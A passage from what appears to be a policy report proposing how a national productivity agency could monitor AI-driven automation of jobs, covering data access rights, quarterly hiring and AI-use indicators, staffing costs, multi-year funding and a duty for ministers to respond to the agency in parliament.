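The entries on public trust are the least certain because they are based on how unions, businesses and politicians have reacted to these bodies rather than on opinion surveys.

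Independence should count for more than AI expertise. An agency can fairly easily add expertise by hiring two engineers or borrowing them from a security institute, but it is much harder to make a body independent if it began as part of a minister's office. An extended productivity agency would start with independence, which takes longest to build.

The trade-off between closeness to ministers and independence is also a reason not to rely on one body for everything. Thomas and Reinstaller argue that no institution can do all of an adviser's jobs equally well.

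A country that can afford two bodies could split the work between them. A specialist institute would test AI systems, negotiate with companies and prepare scenarios for ministers. The productivity agency would publish the regular indicators, including those the institute collects. Australia is already close to this, and would mainly need to have its Productivity Commission publish the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' figures alongside its own productivity estimates.

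### The minimum changes for a widened agency

Five changes would turn an agency that is allowed to study automation into one that monitors it. Adding "AI" to its list of topics would achieve little by itself.

#### A legal right to data

Belgium's law on continuous access to government data is a good starting point. A stronger version would specify the records, including payroll tax, benefits and the business survey, and set a deadline for supplying them. The agency does not need names, so its staff could work on de-identified records inside the statistics office's secure system, as researchers already do in many countries.

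The agency would also need a limited power to question large employers. Australia's agency has this power only during certain inquiries. A government could extend it to a short annual questionnaire on how many entry-level posts each firm had filled, how many it had left empty and which tasks it had given to AI. Firms would object to the paperwork and worry about leaks. Limiting the requirement to perhaps the few hundred largest employers and publishing only totals would address most of these concerns.

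#### A quarterly set of indicators

The set should be short enough for a small team to maintain and should include at least two independent sources on hiring.

| Indicator | Source | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| New hires by age and occupation | Payroll records | Shows a hiring freeze before total employment falls |
| Job advertisements in exposed occupations | Vacancy data | Gives a second, independent signal on hiring |
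| Hours and pay in exposed occupations | Payroll records or a household survey | Catches losses that a headcount misses |
| Share of staff who use AI daily, by size of firm | Business survey | Shows whether AI could plausibly explain a change in hiring |
| Output and hours worked, listed separately | National accounts | Separates growth from staff cuts |
| Length of task that AI can complete, plus a test on office work | Outside testers and the agency's own staff | Suggests which occupations to examine next |

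The law should require the agency to publish on dates announced a year ahead, but let it choose the indicators. If parliament wrote an exposure score or a particular capability test into an act, the agency might have to keep publishing it years after it had stopped being informative.

#### Technical staff

Based on the Australian budget figures, each member of the Commission's staff costs about A$190,000 a year, so a team of ten would cost A$1.9 million. The quarterly business survey described earlier would add A$1 million, and data licences are assumed to add perhaps A$500,000. The total of A$3.4 million is about 9% of the Commission's appropriation.

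A team of ten may be enough to monitor AI-driven automation. Jason Furman, a former chair of the US Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that about ten people using AI could handle much of the council's analytical work, according to EconoTimes. That is one economist's estimate, and AI would not help persuade a tax office to release its records. At least two of the ten should have tested AI systems professionally, and one should know how people do ordinary jobs. Productivity boards in small countries could begin with two or three economists and share technical staff.

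#### Funding for several years

At the pace DEWR estimated, its model would need about 11 quarters to detect a fall in employment reliably. A two-year grant would end before the agency had an answer. If Britain plans to spend its extra £23 million at £10 million a year, the money will last about nine quarters.

Five years of guaranteed funding would be more sensible, with the money earmarked for the indicators so that the agency could not divert it to a more fashionable inquiry. A government could still repeal the guarantee, but it would have to do so openly, whereas it can quietly decline to renew a project.

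#### A duty to comply or explain

The government should have to reply in parliament within a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, whenever the agency reports that an agreed threshold has been passed. Ministers could reject the advice, but they would have to give reasons. Such a deadline would have cut most of the 15 months that New Zealand's government took to answer the inquiry on technology and work.

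A minister could still promise only to "consider" a retraining scheme. The agency could make that harder by listing earlier promises in each bulletin and what happened to them. Reporting to parliament as well as to a minister would also help, because it would give opposition members material for questions as specific as the one Fookes asked. Thomas and Reinstaller note that several European boards already report to parliament while advising the government.
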